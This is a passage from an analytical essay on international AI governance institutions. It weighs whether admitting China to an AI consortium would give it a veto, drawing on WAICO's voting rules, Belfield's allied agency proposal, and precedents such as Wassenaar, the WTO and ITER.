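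The values are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If *p* were 40 per cent, cheating would not be worthwhile even for a side that was certain to win. Aarne and Petrie still conclude that an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could abandon the limits immediately without needing anyone's signature, so China could not hold its rivals to the old rules by refusing to sign.

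### A separate project for allies

Belfield's proposal would limit the effect of any Chinese veto by dividing the work between institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, supplier countries would sell the most advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in a separate partnership with companies.

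China would have no seat in the allied project and so could not block its decisions. Its membership in the agency is less certain. Belfield thinks the main AI developers would be less likely to undercut each other on safety if they were all in one forum. But he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, given the hostility between the US and China, China's objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency would then be much less inclusive than the IAEA, which had 178 member states when he wrote.

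Belfield's plan for the agency does not specify a voting rule. If the agency's founders copied the IAEA's majority voting, China would have no veto even as a member. If they chose consensus, China could block new safety standards or inspection procedures, but the existing ones would remain. The allied project could still adopt stricter standards for itself and continue training models.

A veto in the agency could still affect the chip trade. The agency has to find a country compliant before that country can import large numbers of advanced chips. If it made these findings by consensus, China could block a newcomer's imports by withholding its approval, and the United States could do the same to China. Once a country had qualified, it could keep importing unless the agency found that it had broken the rules, and China could protect a partner by blocking that finding. The supplier governments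 could still refuse export licences themselves. Belfield counts only five places that matter for the supply of advanced chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

He prefers an allied project to one run by a large technology company or a single country because he thinks it could be safer, more secure and more legitimate. He also expects institutions to develop gradually from existing safety institutes and export controls. Inspections would come late, as they did in the nuclear field, where the IAEA agreed on its model inspection rules about 13 years after its founding.

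Belfield acknowledges that the chip agreement might look unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to some countries without nuclear weapons, and that it might antagonise China. It could also encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips. He replies that the export controls in force in 2024 already denied China advanced chips, whereas his agreement would let it regain access by accepting verified safeguards. That offer would be less attractive if the agency excluded China, because Beijing would have to satisfy standards written by American allies while those allies trained frontier models in a project China could not join. Belfield's plan for the allied project leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of its five phases, after the project has absorbed the remaining frontier efforts.

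## Would admitting China trade provocation for a veto?

Admitting China to an AI consortium would probably ease the rivalry less than supporters hope, and it need not give China a veto. The claim that founders would only swap one problem for the other depends on three premises:

1. Excluding China would provoke it to race harder against the members, retaliate or build a rival bloc.
2. Admitting China would remove the provocation.
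3. Admitting China would give it a veto.

### China's own organisation

China has already founded its own AI organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

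China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement on establishing World AI* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement article by article. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no political criteria. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training officials and engineers, and aligning technical standards and governance rules. None of the tasks Magliveras lists would limit which AI systems members can train.

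China has no formal veto in its own organisation. The Council, where all members sit, first tries to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. The table shows the effect of these rules for different numbers of members.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all vote | Objectors needed to block if all vote |
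|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says a decision needs 13 votes when there are 29 members and one vote when there are three, apparently by rounding down, but 13 out of 20 votes is less than two-thirds. With all 38 founders voting, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. China will have plenty of influence without a veto, because it proposed the organisation, hosts it and is ahead of the other members in AI. The Council can also accept money from governments and companies on top of members' annual contributions.

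### Did exclusion provoke it?

WAICO cannot be a response to China's exclusion from a Western AI consortium, because the consortia are still proposals. China announced its plan for WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). But by then the United States had been restricting China's access to chips since 2022, and China was outside several groups that set AI principles. One of them, the Global Partnership on AI, admits countries that share its members' democratic values. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to a summary of the speech in Ground News' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*.

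China would probably have founded something like WAICO even without the chip controls, because its ambition to shape the rules for AI is older than they are. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2021 showing that Beijing had long wanted to make these rules rather than take them from others, and describes WAICO as a way to institutionalise a declaration that China issued in 2023. Cronin's *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* traces WAICO to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad. Basu's *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026) describes a shift in Chinese diplomacy from infrastructure and its technical standards to the norms and institutions of AI governance.

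Exclusion may have made it easier to recruit members. Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026, before the signing, that the organisation would appeal to states that feel like guests in the existing system. They compared 15 AI governance bodies and agreements, and found that only WAICO and the 2023 declaration were both open to every state and focused on sovereignty and development. They predicted that most members would be developing countries, that there would be no political test for entry, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership.

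The first two have held so far. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found no major Western democracy among the 29 signatories, and the agreement has no political test. The overlap with the Global Partnership appears small, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both. These results fit the paper's description of the organisation, but they don't show why China founded it, because a long-planned organisation for developing countries would have attracted much the same members.

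So far WAICO is a mild rival bloc. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, think it most resembles a caucus in which developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums. Asia Society likewise describes an initiative to provide infrastructure and training. Neither describes a joint project to build frontier AI. A Western consortium that pooled its chips and cut off AI trade with outsiders, as MacAskill proposes, would give China a much stronger reason to turn WAICO into such a project. How much exclusion provokes China probably depends more on how the consortium treats outsiders than on the lack of membership itself.

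Excluding China would make it race harder on AI, but it is hard to say how much harder, because China is racing already and nobody has measured the effect. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two American ones.

### Would a seat remove the provocation?

China's response to recent American chip offers suggests that a country may not return to its old policy when others lift a restriction. *The Inversion*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI, reports that after the United States cleared Nvidia's H20 chip for export, China opened a security investigation that amounted to an import ban. Months later the United States allowed sales of the H200, and China still kept it out. By 2025 Chinese-made chips held 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market, up from almost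 nothing a few years earlier. China by then had an industry to protect and a reason to distrust American supply. An offer of membership that includes chips, as MacAskill's does, might therefore be worth less to China than in 2022.

More than 25 years of membership in Wassenaar did not keep Russia from invading Ukraine. It would be unfair to call this a failure of membership, because neither an export control regime nor an AI consortium is designed to prevent wars. But the United States and China could fall out over something unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan or trade, and China would still have its seat. Founders who admit a rival to improve relations therefore need rules that will still work if relations collapse.

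Beijing might accept a seat with little power, as it has done elsewhere. It remains in the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies despite losing votes there, and it wrote a two-thirds rule into its own AI organisation. It also belongs to ITER, an international fusion energy project whose members include the United States, Russia, India and the EU. ITER weights its votes, and Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* gives the EU's share as 45 per cent, against 10 per cent for other members. But many ITER decisions require unanimity, so China's small share understates its power.

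A weak seat in an American-led AI project would be less attractive to China than any of these. Fusion has yet to give any country a commercial or military advantage, and in WAICO China has the influence of a host. Chatham House and Basu both describe a government that wants to set rules, but a member with 23 per cent of the votes and no way to block a decision would mostly be following rules set by others. China might still join for the chips, the profits or relief from trade penalties, but it would be accepting the terms under pressure and could continue to resent the project as a member.

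### Would a seat bring a veto?

Admitting China would give it a veto only if the consortium's rules or its members' habits let a single member block decisions. The founders can write majority voting into the charter, but that may not be enough. The founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) allows a vote when members cannot reach consensus, yet in practice members keep to consensus, which any member present can block by formally objecting. As South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains, an amendment to the article on decision-making takes effect only if every member accepts it, so a government that benefits from the current rule can prevent a change.

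Van den Bossche, in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making*, describes how one member with what he calls "unrelated" grievances blocked the addition of an investment agreement to the WTO's rules. The agreement had the support of 126 members, more than three-quarters of the total, including 90 developing countries. Supporters raised it again at six meetings of the General Council between March 2024 and February 2025.

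The United States has used such power too. According to Infojustice, it alone brought part of the WTO to a halt by refusing to agree to new judges for the appeals body. Infojustice contrasts this with the World Intellectual Property Organization, which also prefers consensus but recently voted to convene the conferences that negotiated its two latest treaties. Founders who want a fallback vote to stay usable should use it early on routine matters, before a member can treat the first vote as a hostile act.

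### The case for admission

The main reason to admit China is that a limit on AI binds only the countries that accept it. If the United States and its allies agreed to stop training more capable models, Chinese developers could carry on and overtake them. This is why Scher and colleagues give China a seat on their treaty's council. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed an international consortium on AI's dangers at the Shanghai conference in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

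A veto could make such a limit more stable. If China agreed to cap its training runs but the other members could change the cap by majority vote, Beijing would have to worry that they might later exempt an American project. That would give it a reason to keep a secret programme as insurance. Washington would have the same worry in a body where China's partners were the majority. If each side could veto changes to the cap, both would have less reason to keep a secret programme. Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimous approval of rules for AI chips for similar reasons.

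This argument applies only to a veto over changes to the limits. A veto over inspections has the opposite effect, because each government would know that the other could use it to hide a violation. The argument is also stronger for loosening the limits than for tightening them, because the limits need tightening as algorithms improve.

Critics can also reply that China could accept restraint without joining a development project. The two governments could agree on limits by treaty, or begin with talks. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, need global action, but the United States and China have to lay the foundation for it. They can do this in meetings between officials, without sharing a data centre or a voting rule.

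### The case against admission

The most familiar objection is that a veto causes delay, and Russia's record supports it. Even a veto that others can get around may hold up a common rule for a year or two. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, a developer could do what the rule was meant to prevent with a ninth of the computing after a two-year delay. Scher and colleagues' emergency changes would close the gap at once, but would last only 30 days if a member then vetoed them.

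Leaks would be harder to repair than obstruction, because members can later outvote or work around an obstructive government but cannot recall a copied model. Fear of leaks is one reason Belfield expects an agency without China. Founders could reduce the danger by letting China take part in decisions about safety rules but denying it access to model weights and unpublished research. China's inspectors would still need to see enough to check that the others were complying, and they could learn from whatever they saw. Keeping China out would not remove the danger either, since it could still spy on the consortium.

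A member can also block one decision to win concessions on another. Grievances unrelated to investment held up the WTO investment agreement, and China could similarly withhold its consent to a safety test until Washington relaxed a tariff or a chip control. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that setting standards can strengthen a country's technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad, and they see Beijing's interest in AI governance in that light. The same incentive applies to any government with AI companies of its own, including the American one. Linking issues also sometimes produces agreement. China accepted the Ross Sea reserve after the sponsors added a zone for krill fishing, a concession that a strict rule against side deals would have excluded.

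### Where the Wassenaar comparison breaks down

Russia's veto has done limited damage because Wassenaar produces a control list, and the other governments can add items Russia blocks to their own law. If an AI consortium only wrote safety standards, its members could do much the same with a standard China blocked.

A consortium that pools chips and model weights would have more to lose. The members who want to go ahead might find that some of their computers are in the objector's territory, or that they cannot decrypt the model without the objector's part of the key. The cost of losing computers can be roughly estimated. At the same threefold rate of algorithmic progress, members who keep a share *s* of the pooled computing fall behind by

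delay in years = ln(1 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln 3

The members lose about four months if they keep 70 per cent, and more than seven if they keep half. Seven months is longer than the six that Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up with a paused United States. These estimates are probably too low, because they leave out the delay from moving staff and the risk that progress slows during the dispute. Losing the weights could be much worse, because the members might have to train the model again.

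Founders can make the consortium easier to leave by keeping each member's chips on its own territory and letting a large majority of members decrypt the weights without any particular government's cooperation. MacAskill's plan has a two-thirds threshold of this kind. But the easier it is for members to take their share and leave, the less the consortium does to stop them from racing each other.

China also differs from Russia in how much the other members need its cooperation. Russia makes no advanced lithography machines, so the Netherlands and Japan could restrict almost the whole supply without its help. China makes some of the best AI models in the world, so a "consortium minus one" could not restrain AI without it, though it could still build AI. For joint development, members lose little by excluding China and could lose a good deal by giving it a veto. For joint restraint, they need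 China's agreement anyway, so a formal veto adds less to the power it already has.

Wassenaar's members would also need Russia's consent to change the consensus rule or create a procedure for suspending members. A new consortium can avoid this problem by agreeing on its voting rule and suspension procedure before China joins.

### Arrangements short of full membership

As an observer, China could attend meetings and read shared safety research without a vote. The founders would risk little but get no promise of restraint from China. The Australia Group's adherents go further and publicly commit to its rules, but they have no vote either. Adherent status suits small states that want to show they are responsible suppliers. China is less likely to be content with it, since China now hosts its own AI organisation and is a full member there.

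Staged admission would let the founders adopt their main rules first and then offer China a vote once it had met agreed conditions, such as opening its data centres to inspectors. This would protect the founders' rules, but they would not have China's restraint at the start. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the years before China's admission might be the ones in which restraint matters most. The founders would also have to convince Beijing that they would honour the offer, and Beijing would not trust a condition that they could reinterpret later. Objective tests would help, but the founders would then have to admit China even if relations had soured in the meantime.

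A more promising arrangement is to give China a veto over a short list of decisions, much as ITER requires unanimity only on certain matters. The list could include new limits on what China may do at home and changes to the voting rule, but leave out budgets, routine safety standards and the other members' projects. Inspections should probably go ahead unless a large majority objects. This would protect China against the decisions it has most reason to fear, without letting it block other decisions to win concessions. However, the other members would be unable to tighten limits on China quickly. Members would probably also disagree about which decisions belong on the list, so the charter would need to name an arbiter they trust.

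Suspension and exit clauses deal with a different problem, a member that joins and then breaks the rules or withdraws. In 2021, members of the chemical weapons agency voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. Magliveras notes that a state leaving WAICO must give at least a year's notice and still meet its earlier commitments. Such clauses are less useful for AI than for money and votes, because a departing government keeps whatever its engineers have learned. A notice period also helps only if inspections continue until it ends. If inspectors left on the day the government gave notice, it would have a year without inspections, which is long enough to train a dangerous model.

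Suspending a country as powerful as China is also awkward. The other members would still want it to observe the limits, but it would have less reason to do so once it had lost its vote. A partial suspension would be safer. For example, the members could cut off China's access to shared chips and research while keeping it bound by the safety rules and entitled to inspect the other members.

Founders could avoid many of these problems by creating separate bodies for safety rules and for development, as Belfield suggests. China would have a vote in the safety body but no part in the development one. Asia Society mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its own advanced models, so both governments may share an interest in controlling who gets the most capable systems.

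It is difficult to decide how much power the safety body should have over the development project. If the project needed the body's permission for each large training run, and the body decided by consensus, China could block training runs by a project it did not belong to. If the body could only advise, China would be accepting limits at home while the allies trained whatever they liked. The body could instead apply the same limits and inspections to the allied project and to Chinese developers, and decide by a large majority that neither bloc controlled. That would give China a real reason to take part, but the United States and its allies would have to give up the freedom to move faster than the common rules allow, which for some of them is the main reason to have their own project.
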